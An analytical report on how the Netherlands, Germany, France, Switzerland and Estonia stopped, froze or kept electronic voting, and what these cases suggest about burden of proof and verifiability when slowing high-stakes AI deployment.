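# Electronic voting moratoria as a precedent for slowing high-stakes AI deployment

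## Voting technologies, moratoria and the question about AI

Electronic voting is the use of electronic equipment to cast or count votes. The Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland and Estonia all adopted some form of it, and in each country critics later argued that the system was insecure or that nobody could properly check it. The authorities then had to decide what to do with a system already in use. The Dutch government went back to paper, Germany's constitutional court struck down the rules for approving the machines, the Swiss authorities stopped and later restarted on a small scale, and Estonia kept using its system while repairing it. What can those who now have to decide whether to slow an artificial intelligence (AI) system learn from these decisions to stop, test or keep electronic voting?

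Whether electronic voting moratoria are a good precedent for slowing high-stakes AI deployment depends partly on why voting systems were hard to trust. Those reasons differ between two technologies that are both often called electronic voting.

### Voting computers and internet voting

A voting computer is an electronic machine in a polling station that records and counts votes in software. Voters still come in person, and an official checks their names against a list. The company Nedap made the most common Dutch model. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes it as a panel with one button per candidate, a 1980s processor and a memory that held the votes in arbitrary order. Its program sat on replaceable chips, and anyone who swapped them could make the machine store votes for one party as votes for another in a way that was practically impossible to detect.

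Dutch campaigners objected to the phrase "voting machine" because a machine suggests one fixed function, and this was a computer that would run any program. They demonstrated this by getting the same hardware to play chess. Jacobs and Pieters thought "computer" was the better word but kept "machine" out of habit. French and German officials also say "machine" for the same kind of equipment.

Internet voting lets people vote online from their own devices, without a polling station, booth or officials. Security depends on the voter's phone or laptop, the network and central servers, and nobody can see whether a relative or an employer is standing beside the voter (postal voting has the same weakness). Tampering with one voting computer changes the result at one polling station, whereas a flaw in a central voting server can affect every online vote. However, designers of internet voting knew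 from the start that the network was insecure, so Jacobs and Pieters expected them to put more effort into checking.

### Why a secret vote is hard to check

Banks also move valuable records through software, mostly well, and they can trace errors because each transfer names both parties. A customer who sees a wrong amount on a statement complains, and the bank traces the payment. Elections can't rely on this remedy because the ballot is secret. Many countries introduced the secret ballot in the nineteenth century because a person who can observe a vote can buy it or punish it. Organisers must know who has voted, to stop anyone voting twice, but must not be able to find out how they voted, so no one can check the votes afterwards by matching each to its voter. A receipt showing the voter's choice would not solve this, since the voter could show it to a buyer.

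A paper ballot box solves this physically. Witnesses see the empty box, voters drop in identical folded papers, the papers mix, and witnesses watch the count. Software has no equivalent that a bystander can watch. The Nedap machine let officials compare the votes per candidate with the votes per party and the overall total. But all these figures came from the machine's own memory, so a machine that had recorded votes wrongly would still have produced sums that agreed.

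Designers have responded with two kinds of check. Individual verifiability lets a voter check that the system registered the vote as intended. Universal verifiability lets independent checkers confirm that the registered votes were counted correctly. An election needs both, because the result can be wrong if votes are altered when they are registered or miscounted later. Swiss law combines them as "complete verifiability", which depends on at least one server component being trustworthy.

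For voting computers the simplest aid is a printed ballot that the voter inspects and that officials can recount by hand. Internet voting relies on cryptography. In the Estonian design of 2009, for example, the voter's computer encrypted the vote and then added the voter's digital signature, so that the signature proved who was voting while the encryption hid the choice. The remaining difficulty is to count such votes without opening them one by one under their owners' names. Jacobs and Pieters explain two techniques for this:

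- In a mix-net, several authorities shuffle the encrypted votes in turn, and each proves that it changed only the order. Nobody can then trace a vote back to its voter unless all the authorities collude.
- Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on votes that stay encrypted. Write E(v) for the encrypted form of a vote v, where v is 1 for a candidate and 0 otherwise. In a suitable scheme E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b), so officials can multiply all the encrypted votes together and decrypt only the product, which gives the candidate's total.

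Both techniques still require voters to trust something. Most such encryption is secure only because certain mathematical problems take too long to solve on present computers. Someone who stores encrypted votes today may be able to read them in a later decade, and the secrecy of those votes could not then be restored. Ordinary voters also cannot follow the proofs. This difficulty was decisive in Germany, where the constitutional court required that citizens be able to check an election without expert knowledge.

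Research since 2009 has narrowed the gap between electronic and paper voting but has not closed it. Véronique Cortier, a French specialist in electronic voting, said in June 2026 that electronic voting cannot yet match the security of paper voting as France organises it for presidential elections. Sibaud (2026) quotes her remark in a post on a French free-software site about an article in the newspaper *Mediapart*. The post also gives a lay version of the German concern, saying that citizens need only be able to read and add to monitor a paper vote, but must rely on auditors and suppliers for an electronic one.

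### What counts as a moratorium

In this report, a moratorium is a stop on use or expansion that an authority imposes and intends to review. A ban may later be repealed, but imposing one involves no commitment to review it.

Several other situations also leave polling stations without electronic voting and are easily mistaken for moratoria. A regulator may withdraw approval from one model while a competitor's model stays in service. A supplier may leave the market for its own reasons, with no obligation to conduct a review. And most places without electronic voting never introduced it, so we can learn little from them about how a government behaves once it has a working system, a budget line and satisfied users, which is the situation that matters for AI. A limited trial counts as use, although it is capped in size and depends on renewed permission. Governments can use a trial to introduce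 electronic voting cautiously or to resume it after a stop.

### The French freeze

French officials call their freeze on voting machines a moratorium, but it only partly fits the definition. The interior ministry first authorised the machines in 1969, and the electoral code lets municipalities of more than 3,500 inhabitants use them if the state's representative in the department has put those municipalities on a list. Fabienne Balussou, the senior ministry official in charge of elections, described the freeze under oath in February 2025, in a hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission d'enquête concernant l'organisation des élections en France* (2025). She said that since 2008 no further municipality may acquire machines, though those that already had them may keep using them, and that the reason was the potential risk to computer security. According to the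 inquiry's final report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête concernant l'organisation des élections* (2025), 63 municipalities use the machines, with about 1.3 million voters, some 3% of the electorate.

This plainly stopped expansion, but the review is harder to find. In September 2017 the interior ministry announced that the government wished to ban the machines, as the deputy Saint-Martin reminded the chamber in *Utilisation des machines à voter*. A year later the Senate's law committee recommended ending the freeze and approving a new generation of equipment. The government did neither. It delivered a report on the options in December 2021, thirteen years after the freeze began, and only because a law passed that February required one.

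In a written question of December 2024, *Levée du moratoire relatif à l'utilisation des machines à voter*, the deputy Pauget complained that the freeze also blocks the approval of new models, so a town cannot replace a machine that breaks down. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale cites an earlier parliamentary report saying that machines bought before 2008 are still in use and have never been updated. The freeze thus limited how many voters were exposed to the risk but left those voters with aging equipment. France's court of auditors suggested that the ministry should at least let existing users buy safer machines or update their software.

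Pauget argued that no incident had cast doubt on a French result since 2004. The association of user towns pointed to its procedures: seals on the stored machines, a test of the buttons in front of opposition representatives, a printed ticket at the close of voting, and a comparison between the number of votes and the signatures on the register. These steps would catch a mislabelled button or a missing block of votes, but not a program that worked correctly during the test and then moved votes between candidates during the vote. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told the inquiry that the current protocols reduce none of the risks it has identified, and singled out weak protection of the machines in storage between the two rounds of an election.

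The clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Without paper to recount, outsiders could not tell an honest machine from a well-hidden fraud. There is some evidence of smaller problems. Sibaud quotes a report on the 2024 elections which found, on average, 3.5 to 4.5 times as many discrepancies between votes and signatures where a voting computer was in use. These discrepancies don't prove fraud, since a voter may sign the register and leave without completing the vote, but nobody can determine their cause from a paperless machine.

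ANSSI's preferred fix includes a printed ballot for each vote, as in Belgium and India. The towns that use voting machines oppose it. They say it would complicate voting and bring back the paper they had avoided using, and that small differences between the electronic and paper counts would lead to legal challenges that do not arise now. In the last objection, they seem to me too ready to prefer not knowing, because any difference between the counts would have existed before anyone printed a ballot.

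By mid-2025 the government had still not decided what to do about the freeze. Antoine Léaument, who wrote the inquiry's report, saw two options, lifting the freeze or banning the machines, and leaned towards ending the authorisation. In May a minister promised the inquiry that a technical working group would meet again to settle the matter, and on 3 June the ministry still referred to a "possible" lifting in its reply to Pauget. On 26 January 2026 the ministry issued a circular on the use of voting machines in the municipal elections of 15 and 22 March. *Les elections municipales et communautaires* (2026), a guide for local officials from Haute-Garonne Ingénierie-ATD, lists the circular among its references. The government had therefore not banned the machines, and the freeze, which was supposed to be provisional, appears to remain in place in late 2026, eighteen years after it began.

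### The four main cases

The French freeze had no end date and no stated test for lifting it. The four countries below reached firmer decisions in different ways.

| Country | Technology | Trigger | Decision-maker | Decision | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Voting computers | Campaigners' security findings, 2006; two critical commissions, 2007 | National government | Return to paper, 2008 | Paper ballots |
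| Germany | Voting computers | Legal challenge to their use in the 2005 federal election | Federal Constitutional Court | Machine rules unconstitutional, 3 March 2009 | Paper ballots; no outright ban on machines |
| Switzerland | Internet voting | Flaws in the Swiss Post system, 2019 | Federal government, cantons and Swiss Post | Halt in 2019; limited trials again from 2023 | Trials in six cantons, for part of the electorate |
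| Estonia | Internet voting | Critical outside security analysis, 2014; flaw in identity-card chips, 2017 | National electoral authorities | Continued use, with repairs | In use nationwide alongside paper |

Strictly speaking, hardly any of these is a moratorium. Estonia never stopped using electronic voting. The Netherlands withdrew it, and NDI's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, an account by an American democracy-support organisation, describes a full return to manual voting after the second commission had recommended paper. In Germany, according to *Voting machines* (2022) by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal returning officer, the law that permits voting machines survived. The court objected to an ordinance that failed to ensure that citizens could check the machines, which could return if that check were ensured.

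Switzerland comes closest to a pause, because it halted e-voting, reviewed it and then restarted it. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting* reports over 300 trials in 15 cantons since 2004, under the motto "security before speed". The current trials, in Lucerne, Basel-Stadt, St Gallen, Graubünden, Thurgau and Neuchâtel, need federal licences and use a system with complete verifiability that independent experts examine. As a precedent for slowing AI, the voting cases therefore offer one good example of a pause and several examples of other ways a state can respond to evidence against a system.

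### Development and deployment of AI

These decisions governed the use of voting systems in public elections, and none of them forbade anyone to design, build or study such systems. AI has a similar distinction between development (designing and training a system) and deployment (putting it into real use). The voting cases give little direct support to proposals to halt the training of more powerful models, because those proposals concern development. The cases are much more relevant to proposals to delay deploying an existing system until somebody has shown that it is fit for a particular task.

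The boundary between development and deployment is less clear for AI than for voting. A voting computer has no effect while it sits in a warehouse, but a company can use a new model for its own coding and research before any customer sees it. This report counts that internal use as deployment.

Most AI deployments need nothing like an election's safeguards. Three kinds count as high-stakes here. The first is AI used in public decisions about people's rights, such as whether someone receives a benefit, a visa or bail. The second is medical or safety-critical use, where an error can injure or kill. The third is the release of the most capable models, whether as a service or as files anyone can download and run.

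Not all high-stakes uses of AI share the difficulty that secrecy creates for voting. When an agency refuses someone a benefit, the decision is recorded under that person's name, and they can appeal. A hospital can compare an AI system's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients, whereas no later event reveals the true result of a miscounted paperless election. Checking should therefore be easier in these two areas than it was for voting computers, provided that someone keeps the records and lets outsiders see them. Releasing a very capable model is harder to judge in advance, because users will find purposes that no tester tried, and the developer cannot withdraw the model's files once they are public.

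## The burden of proof in the Dutch withdrawal of voting computers

In a dispute over a voting system, the burden of proof determines whether its operator must show that it is safe or its critics must show that it is dangerous. In the Netherlands, the critics carried this burden until 2006. By the end of 2007 it had passed to the state, which could not show that its voting computers counted correctly and stopped using them. The case against the computers did not rest on proven fraud.

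### Approval as proof

In 2006, about 90 per cent of Dutch voters used the Nedap ES3B voting computer, according to Gonggrijp and Hengeveld's *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*. Officials trusted it because its type had been approved. Under rules dating from 1997, a testing institute examined a prototype and declared that it met the requirements, and the minister then approved it. At least once every four years, the institute picked one more machine from a batch of ten or more supplied by the manufacturer and checked it.

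The research organisation TNO had helped write these rules and was the only institute the minister appointed to apply them. A government commission of two, Hermans and Van Twist, later examined how this had come about. Their report, *Stemmachines, een verweesd dossier* ("Voting machines, an orphaned file", 2007), found that the ministry did not know what TNO's test plan contained. Officially, the ministry did not receive the test reports, only a letter from the supplier with TNO's declaration attached.

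The requirements mainly concerned accidents. Votes had to survive a power cut or a component failure, and the memory needed enough redundancy for a provable failure rate of one in a million. Jacobs and Pieters point out that the section on reliability and security did not mention recounts and mostly concerned correct operation under normal circumstances. No rule covered how municipalities stored, moved or guarded the machines.

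Ministers treated the absence of known errors as a reason not to check for them. In 1997 State Secretary Kohnstamm declined to require a paper trail (a printed record of each vote) on the grounds that one could assume the machine's printout matched the votes cast. In August 2005 Minister Pechtold told parliament that no vote had been lost since the machines were introduced, so a physical recount was unnecessary. As with the French machines, the absence of known errors was weak evidence of accuracy because there was nothing to recount.

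There had been warnings. Kohnstamm himself had second thoughts in 1998 and asked the electoral council, the Kiesraad, about a paper trail, but the resulting study did not address this. In 1999 it found errors in the software that added up results across polling stations. The minister promised an approval procedure for that software, but eight years later there was still none. When Irish experts questioned Nedap's machines in 2004, the Dutch minister assured parliament that the Dutch ones were reliable. Ireland decided within days not to use its machines, but the ministry never told parliament.

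### The campaigners' study

Amsterdam switched from paper to voting computers in March 2006, later than almost every other municipality. Rop Gonggrijp, the founder of the country's first internet provider, and several other computer experts responded with a campaign called "We do not trust voting computers". According to the National Democratic Institute's *Netherlands* (2013), they began with freedom of information requests and posted the resulting documents online. Sdu, the smaller of the two suppliers, which made Amsterdam's machines, went to court to have the documents removed and lost.

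The campaigners then borrowed an ES3B from one municipality on 23 August 2006 and bought two more from another on 6 September. They had neither the manufacturer's consent nor the source code. Because they wanted to publish before the parliamentary election of 22 November, they released their first results in early October, after about five weeks' work.

Their main demonstration was a modified version of Nedap's program. It set aside a chosen percentage of the votes as they came in and allocated them only when voting closed. If too few people had voted for a real election, the program treated the session as a test and recorded the votes as cast. Otherwise it gave them to a party the attacker had chosen. It identified this party by name, so an attacker could install the program before the candidate lists existed and leave it in place for years. The ministry had argued that tampering during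 production made no sense because nobody knew the lists at that stage.

The campaigners installed the program by replacing chips inside the machine, which they did on national television in less than five minutes. A single key fitted all 8,000 machines. It was a type common on office furniture, and the campaigners ordered a hundred copies online without difficulty.

Officials could try to catch such a program by taking random machines out of service on election day, casting a known set of votes on them and comparing the totals. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld described a version that would defeat this test. It would falsify the count only after an accomplice, while voting normally, had pressed an agreed button that had no other function, so testers who did not know about the button would see correct totals.

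The second demonstration concerned ballot secrecy. The ES3B's display gave off a faint radio signal, which changed pitch when an accented letter appeared. The display showed one large party, the CDA, as "Christen Democratisch Appèl", so a person with a cheap receiver could hear when a voter selected it. The team picked up the signal a few metres from each of its three machines, and up to 25 metres from one.

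The two researchers acknowledged that these results had limits. They had tested three machines, and others might have radiated much more or much less. They had taken only a cursory look at the software that municipalities used to prepare elections. They also did not try to show that anyone had manipulated a real election.

Gonggrijp and Hengeveld's most important finding for the burden of proof was that the ES3B met every Dutch legal requirement because none of them covered deliberate attack. They compared this to a building that satisfies the building code and then falls down for no apparent reason, in which case one should suspect the code. Until then, a minister could answer any doubt by pointing to the approval, but the study made clear that approval showed only that the machines could withstand damp and power cuts.

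### The autumn of 2006

The ministry first planned its own publicity campaign, but both suppliers opposed publishing their source code, and TNO advised against a press conference, saying it could not guarantee everything under the existing rules. In October the minister, Nicolaï, turned to practical measures. Nedap replaced the reprogrammable chips with write-once chips, and every machine received a seal. Nicolaï told parliament that nobody could now open a machine unnoticed.

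Neither measure did much to prevent the attack shown on television. The new chips still sat in sockets, so an attacker could replace them instead of reprogramming them. A seal could not stop the person applying it from changing the chip first. Before the election, the Netherlands Forensic Institute tested some sealed machines and found that in certain cases someone could still swap the vote memory without leaving a trace. Nicolaï told parliament this in confidence.

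Nicolaï also asked the intelligence service, the AIVD, to measure the machines' radio signals. Nedap's remedy was simply to leave the accents out of names on the display, and three of its four types passed; the fourth was no longer in use. The Sdu machines had much larger screens, and the testers could pick up the image in front of the voter from tens of metres away. On 30 October, three weeks before the election, he suspended the Sdu machines' approval. This affected 1,200 machines, according to the National Democratic Institute, and 35 municipalities used them, according to *SP intrekken stemcomputervergunning terecht* (2006), an article in the Dutch computing magazine Computable. Amsterdam went back to paper, while Eindhoven and Tilburg borrowed more Nedap machines.

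The suspension was the first real shift in the burden of proof. Sdu now had to show that its machine was acceptable, without the minister having to show that anyone had eavesdropped on a voter. The company submitted one version after another over the next two and a half months. None passed, even after Sdu won a civil case that required the AIVD to test several more.

Sdu had some reason to feel badly treated. Nicolaï had said he would accept signals that carried no further than about five metres and took advanced equipment to read, but the technical definition behind this limit stayed secret because the AIVD worked with classified NATO standards. Hermans and Van Twist supported the suspension but listed the secrecy as a concern. A state that asks a supplier to prove its system is safe should also tell the supplier what would count as proof.

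Oddly, the radio signals led to a suspension and the exchangeable chips only to seals, even though altered software could change who wins. Hermans and Van Twist suggest this was because the constitution guarantees a secret ballot, which gave the campaigners a legal argument the minister could not ignore, whereas no legal text dealt with chips or source code. The state thus first accepted the burden of proof on ballot secrecy, where existing law gave it no choice.

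The election went ahead, with Nedap machines in most municipalities. Hermans and Van Twist reported no attempts at eavesdropping or manipulation that day, and fewer incidents than usual, though they could report only attempts that somebody had noticed.

### Two commissions

Parliament and the minister had agreed that outsiders should examine the whole subject, and Nicolaï set up two commissions. He asked Hermans, a politician of the liberal VVD, and Van Twist, a professor of public administration, to examine how the government had come to approve the machines. They reported in April 2007 that voting machines had become a subject for which nobody took responsibility.

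Each body could hold another responsible. Municipalities chose the machines but relied on the minister's approval, which in turn relied on TNO. TNO applied the rules as written and did not raise new risks such as radio signals. HEC, a consultancy, chaired the working groups. The ministry thought HEC was steering the technical content, while HEC thought it was only guiding the process. The Kiesraad warned several times that nobody tested the software for calculating results, but it depended on the software's maker, Groenendaal, and did nothing to find another supplier. The ministry's intranet listed one of Groenendaal's partners as an adviser to the Kiesraad.

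As a result, nobody in government had ever done a risk analysis of the machines, and the ministry had hardly any staff who could have judged one. A state can't show that a system is safe if no official has the task of finding out. Before 2006 the burden of proof lay with the critics largely because nobody in government had taken it up.

Hermans and Van Twist did not recommend abolishing voting computers. They thought no doubt had arisen about the validity of past results. They wanted the rules repaired quickly, with a way to recount votes and with security requirements that the minister would revise every two years.

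The second commission, the Adviescommissie inrichting verkiezingsproces, chaired by F. Korthals Altes, went further. It had to advise on how the Netherlands should vote in future, and its members included Bart Jacobs, co-author of the history cited above. It published its advice, *Stemmen met vertrouwen* ("Voting with confidence"), on 27 September 2007. The commission assessed each way of voting against eight safeguards, including transparency, verifiability and secrecy, and accepted that none satisfies all of them completely.

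Paper ballots did best on transparency and verifiability. The existing machines failed on both, and when officials tried to recount votes on one, it could only print the same total again. The commission also concluded that nobody could vouch for the machines' integrity. It held that the lack of any way to check them was itself the defect, though it did not claim that they had miscounted. This placed the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use them.

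The commission described hand counting as slow and prone to error, and noted that 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of paper votes were invalid or blank. It therefore proposed a vote printer. The voter would choose on a screen, check a printed ballot and put it in a box. A separate device would then count the ballots, taking 15 to 30 minutes per polling station. The commission rejected the more familiar design, in which the machine stores the vote and also prints a copy, partly because voters would still have to trust the stored version and partly because the two counts might disagree.

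### The loss of approval

Bijleveld-Schouten, the state secretary now in charge, had belonged to the second commission for its first few weeks, before she joined the government. On the day the commission reported, she wrote to parliament that she would withdraw the 1997 approval rules (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2007).

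Four days later, on 1 October, a court ruled on the approval of the Nedap machines. Computable reports that the campaigners had challenged the approval over the lack of any test of essential parts, the poor seals and what they called a sham inspection of the vote memories. The Register's *Dutch pull the plug on e-voting* reports that the judge found the machines used in the two most recent elections had not been adequately authorised, but that the results stayed valid. Accounts differ on which court this was. *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* (2007), from the European digital rights organisation EDRi, names Alkmaar, whereas the National Democratic Institute names Amsterdam. Alkmaar seems more likely, since EDRi was writing within the month and the institute's later account is wrong about other events of that autumn.

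The official text in Staatscourant's *Intrekking Regeling voorwaarden en goedkeuring stemmachines 1997* (2007) shows that Bijleveld-Schouten issued the withdrawal on 17 October, although the National Democratic Institute attributes it to parliament. Every approval under the old rules lapsed when the withdrawal took effect. Her explanation shows that after the first commission's report she had meant to patch the rules temporarily, but after the second she decided that the changes needed were too large for that. Nedap appealed unsuccessfully against both the judgment and the withdrawal.

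The court and State Secretary Bijleveld-Schouten reached the same result for different reasons. The judge asked whether the state had followed a proper approval procedure. Bijleveld-Schouten accepted that even a properly approved machine provided no proof that it had counted correctly. Only her reason applies to other systems that comply with weak rules.

### Possible fraud and actual fraud

A supporter of the machines could fairly object that if the possibility of fraud were enough to withdraw them, every other way of voting would have to go too. Officials can swap or spoil paper ballots, and tired people miscount them. The second commission wrote that no election process is free of risk. It wanted to keep proxy voting, in which a voter must tell someone else their choice and trust that person to carry it out. It even recommended internet voting for Dutch citizens abroad, because they would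 otherwise have great trouble voting.

Hardly anyone in the dispute applied such a strict rule. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld considered an attack on secrecy practical only if it was much easier than hiding a small camera in the polling station. Nicolaï tolerated signals within five metres. Both standards were based on comparing risks, so the important comparison is between the machines and paper.

The usual first answer is scale, which is only partly convincing because the large-scale danger came from insiders. Someone at the supplier or on a maintenance team could have altered hundreds of machines during ordinary work. To do the same with paper, a conspirator would need helpers in hundreds of polling stations on one evening, with witnesses in the room. An outsider, by contrast, had to open the machines one at a time. Rotterdam kept about 400 in an old building without an alarm, and at five minutes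 each, a lone intruder would have needed some 33 hours to alter them all.

The stronger argument against the ES3B is that it left no independent record of the votes. After a dishonest paper count the ballots still exist, but the ES3B left only its own memory. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld expected that even if investigators later found a strange chip, it would be hard to establish whether it had moved votes, and to whom.

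It is also unreasonable to demand that critics first prove a real fraud when the state chose machines that did not produce the evidence needed. The machines it bought kept no independent record of the votes, so critics could not have met that demand even if fraud had been common.

The Dutch case therefore supports a narrower principle than "possible fraud is enough". A demonstrated possibility of serious harm justifies stopping a system when the operator could not tell whether the harm had already happened and people have a tolerable alternative. Paper was a tolerable alternative. The municipalities that lost their Sdu machines had three weeks' notice, and booths, ballots and pencils were available wherever paper voting took place on 22 November.

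This principle can favour either the company or its critics when applied to AI. A company that keeps no usable record of its system's decisions cannot defend the system by saying that nobody has reported any harm. But if outsiders have searched good records and found no harm, that is real evidence that the system is safe, and a critic who shows only that harm is conceivable has a weak case.

### After the withdrawal

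In November 2007 the state secretary proposed removing the power to make new approval rules as well. The electoral council (Kiesraad) responded within a week of her request, in *Advies inzake wijziging Kiesbesluit* (2007), and the change followed by decree. The explanatory note in Staatsblad (2007) shows that the election statute still provided a basis for voting by means other than paper ballots. The Netherlands had removed the procedure by which a supplier could get a voting computer approved, without banning voting computers outright or setting a date to review the decision.

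The government had accepted that a voting system must be open to checking, and its own advisers had described one that would be, but a supplier who built their proposed vote printer in 2008 would have had nowhere to submit it. This was the weakest part of the Dutch response. The withdrawal also disadvantaged voters who could not read a ballot, because eleven municipalities had used machines with audio for them in March 2006 and paper offered no equivalent.

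By December 2013, according to the National Democratic Institute, the Netherlands had adopted neither the vote printer that the commission recommended in 2007 nor any other electronic option. The ministry was instead testing new ballot designs that would help blind voters, allow it to send ballots electronically to citizens abroad and make counting easier, possibly with some technology. Dutch voters still use paper ballots in late 2026.

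## The German requirement that citizens can check an election without expert knowledge

German towns used voting machines closely related to the Dutch Nedap model, and Germany also went back to paper. The Dutch state gave up its machines because it could not show that they counted correctly, while Germany did so because its Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 3 March 2009 that citizens must be able to check the count themselves. Under that rule, a machine can be unlawful even if it records every vote correctly. The court never decided whether the Nedap machines were secure.

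### The machines and the complaint

German law has allowed mechanical vote counters since 1956. When Nedap applied for approval of an electronic model in 1997, the existing rules did not fit it, so the interior ministry amended them in 1999. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2009), roughly two million eligible voters in five states voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. *E-vote in elections to the German Bundestag*, a presentation by an interior ministry official (Seedorf, 2013), gives figures of 1,850 machines, compared with 90,000 polling stations, and two million voters out of 60 million.

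As with the Dutch machines, the machine's memory held the only record of the votes. The federal technical institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, had examined sample machines, and the manufacturer declared that the ones it delivered were identical to them. The interior ministry refused to publish the institute's test reports or the documents Nedap had supplied for the tests, saying they contained company secrets.

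Two voters objected to the election. Such objections go first to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, which rejected both in December 2006. It argued that people could presume a technical system worked if it had passed a special examination beforehand. It also accepted the ministry's view that manipulation was possible in theory but hardly conceivable in practice.

The two then went to the constitutional court. One of them argued that he should not have to prove that the machines had changed the result, because they left no way to prove it. The court also heard from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that had worked with the Dutch campaigners on their machine study, but it decided the case only on the ground that citizens could not check the machines. It left open whether the machines met the technical rules that applied to them, whether officials had tested them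 properly and whether the ministry should have published the reports.

### From democratic authority to the citizen's own check

The court derived its requirement from the constitution's commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law. An election transfers authority from the people to members of parliament, and the legitimacy of later state decisions depends on that transfer. People must therefore be able to trust it, and the court insisted that this trust be "well-founded". Citizens need a way to detect manipulation and to refute unjustified suspicions of it.

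Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that an election in a republic is the joint concern of all citizens, so monitoring it is their task too. The government's duty to run elections properly is not enough by itself. Under the requirement of public examinability, each citizen must be able to follow and verify the central steps of an election reliably, without special technical knowledge.

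The requirement applies to the essential steps of an election, above all casting votes and determining the result. The court did not give everyone a right to verify every technical detail, which the ministry had warned would go too far. Officials may, for example, prepare figures out of public view for a committee that then establishes the result in public. Voters still mark their ballots in secret.

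Computers make this requirement harder to meet because nobody can watch a calculation inside a machine, which makes software errors difficult to notice, and because a single faulty or altered program can affect every machine that runs it. The court considered fraud with paper ballots virtually impossible under the existing rules, or at least laborious and very likely to be discovered. It therefore demanded special precautions for voting computers.

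The most important precaution is that votes may not be stored only in electronic memory. Voters must be able to verify that the machine has recorded their vote accurately, at least as the basis for a later recount. An on-screen message that the machine has registered the vote is not enough.

The Nedap machines failed this test. As in France, officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, but this would not reveal an altered vote. The Bundestag had pointed out that officials could print the stored votes as marked ballot papers and count them by hand, but the printouts would only show what was in the machine's memory.

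### Why testing and published source code were not enough

The interior ministry also relied on the combined effect of many safeguards: the institute tested samples, local authorities stored and checked the machines, each polling station determined its own result, and electoral fraud was a crime. Official testing can give citizens a reason to trust the testers, but the court held that such safeguards cannot make up for citizens' inability to check the election themselves.

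The court also thought that publishing the test reports and the source code, as the complainants had demanded, would contribute little to public checking. Only specialists could evaluate the documents, and the documents concerned a stage long before the vote. This view is more surprising, because critics of secret software often treat openness as the remedy.

Even voters who could program would not have been able to tell from the published code whether the machine in the polling station was running it when they voted. Nedap's machines displayed checksums, short values computed from the software that should change if someone alters it. But one complainant pointed out that the installed software computed these values itself, so an altered program could have displayed the expected ones.

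The constitution allows exceptions to public examinability for the sake of other constitutional interests. The court considered three possible grounds for one:

- **Fewer mistakes.** Machines can prevent spoiled ballots and counting errors, which helps to give every vote equal weight. But a machine that also produces a record the voter can check would bring the same benefit, so this is no reason to give up checking.
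- **Secrecy.** The Bundestag had seen a conflict between a secret vote and a public one. The court saw none, because voters can check in private that the machine has recorded their own vote correctly.
- **Speed.** Nothing in the constitution requires a result shortly after the polls close, and paper elections already produced a provisional result within hours.

The court upheld the statute permitting voting machines because its wording allows for machines with an independent record, but struck down the ministry's ordinance because it did not require one. The judges declined to read this requirement into the ordinance because a machine could be made checkable in several ways and nothing in the ordinance indicated which to choose. The ministry had also told them that it considered such checks neither legally necessary nor useful.

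The judgment describes some voting machines that would be acceptable. One kind records the vote electronically and also prints a ballot for the voter to check. With others, the voter marks a paper ballot, and a digital pen or a scanner records the vote electronically. The judges left open whether other technology might also satisfy the constitution.

### Why the 2005 result stood

The two voters wanted the affected constituencies to vote again on paper, but the court refused, and the Bundestag elected in 2005 stayed in office. The ministry had approved the machines without a valid legal basis, but that alone could not have changed who won a seat. The lack of any effective check was more serious. Even if it had affected seats, the court held, a remedy may go only as far as the error requires. The court found that the interest in keeping an elected parliament outweighed the error, because there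 was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been manipulated, and the authorities had violated the constitution unintentionally, while the law was still unclear.

The court inferred from the absence of any such sign that the effect on parliament was "marginal at most", but this inference is weak. As in France and the Netherlands, a clean record is poor evidence about machines that keep no independent record. The small share of voters who used the machines supports the court's estimate better, though the court did not make that argument. Refusing to order a repeat election was still reasonable, because a repeat would certainly have caused considerable disruption in response to an error that nobody could measure. No investigation could have recovered the votes as people had cast them.

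The court required different evidence for barring a machine and for overturning a past result. Before using a machine, the state must ensure that citizens can check it, and critics need not show that it has ever failed. To overturn a past result, critics need some sign of actual error, but one complainant had said the machines made such signs impossible to find. Therefore, if citizens cannot check a machine on election day, using it is unlawful, but the result is very hard to overturn later because they lack evidence of error.

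### Postal votes, scanned ballots and cryptographic proofs

Postal voting is hard to reconcile with the court's standard because voters can't see what happens to their ballots after posting them. The Bundestag had cited postal voting in defence of the machines. The court replied that postal voting is a justified exception because it lets as many people as possible take part, which is itself a constitutional aim.

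Budurushi, Henning and Volkamer report in *Vote Casting in any preferred Constituency* that use of the postal voting exception grew from 4.9 per cent of voters in 1957 to about 21.4 per cent in 2009, partly because the state had relaxed the conditions for applying. They ask whether postal voting in its present form still satisfies the principle that elections must be public, though they regard it as indispensable for people who can't reach a polling station.

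The case for extending the same exception to internet voting is weaker. A postal vote is still a piece of paper that the voter marked, and ordinary observers can watch officials count it. Internet voting would remove this check as well. Postal voting also already serves people who cannot come in person, so internet voting would have to bring in additional voters to justify a further loss of public control.

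Scanned paper ballots fit the standard much better than Nedap machines do. The voter produces the record, and anyone who can count can check the scanner's total. But the court required only that citizens can check the result reliably, and did not say how many ballots officials must recount or who may demand a recount. If nobody counts the paper, a fault in the scanner could go unnoticed as easily as a fault in a Nedap machine.

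Langer, Schmidt and Volkamer, in *Verifizierbarkeit elektronischer Wahlen* (July 2009), question why anyone who distrusts a voting machine should trust the records it prints. Voters can read the paper before they cast it, so they can spot a false printout. But a machine could still print the right name and store the wrong one, and only a hand count of the paper would reveal this. Printed records are therefore useful only if enough voters read them and someone counts enough of them by hand.

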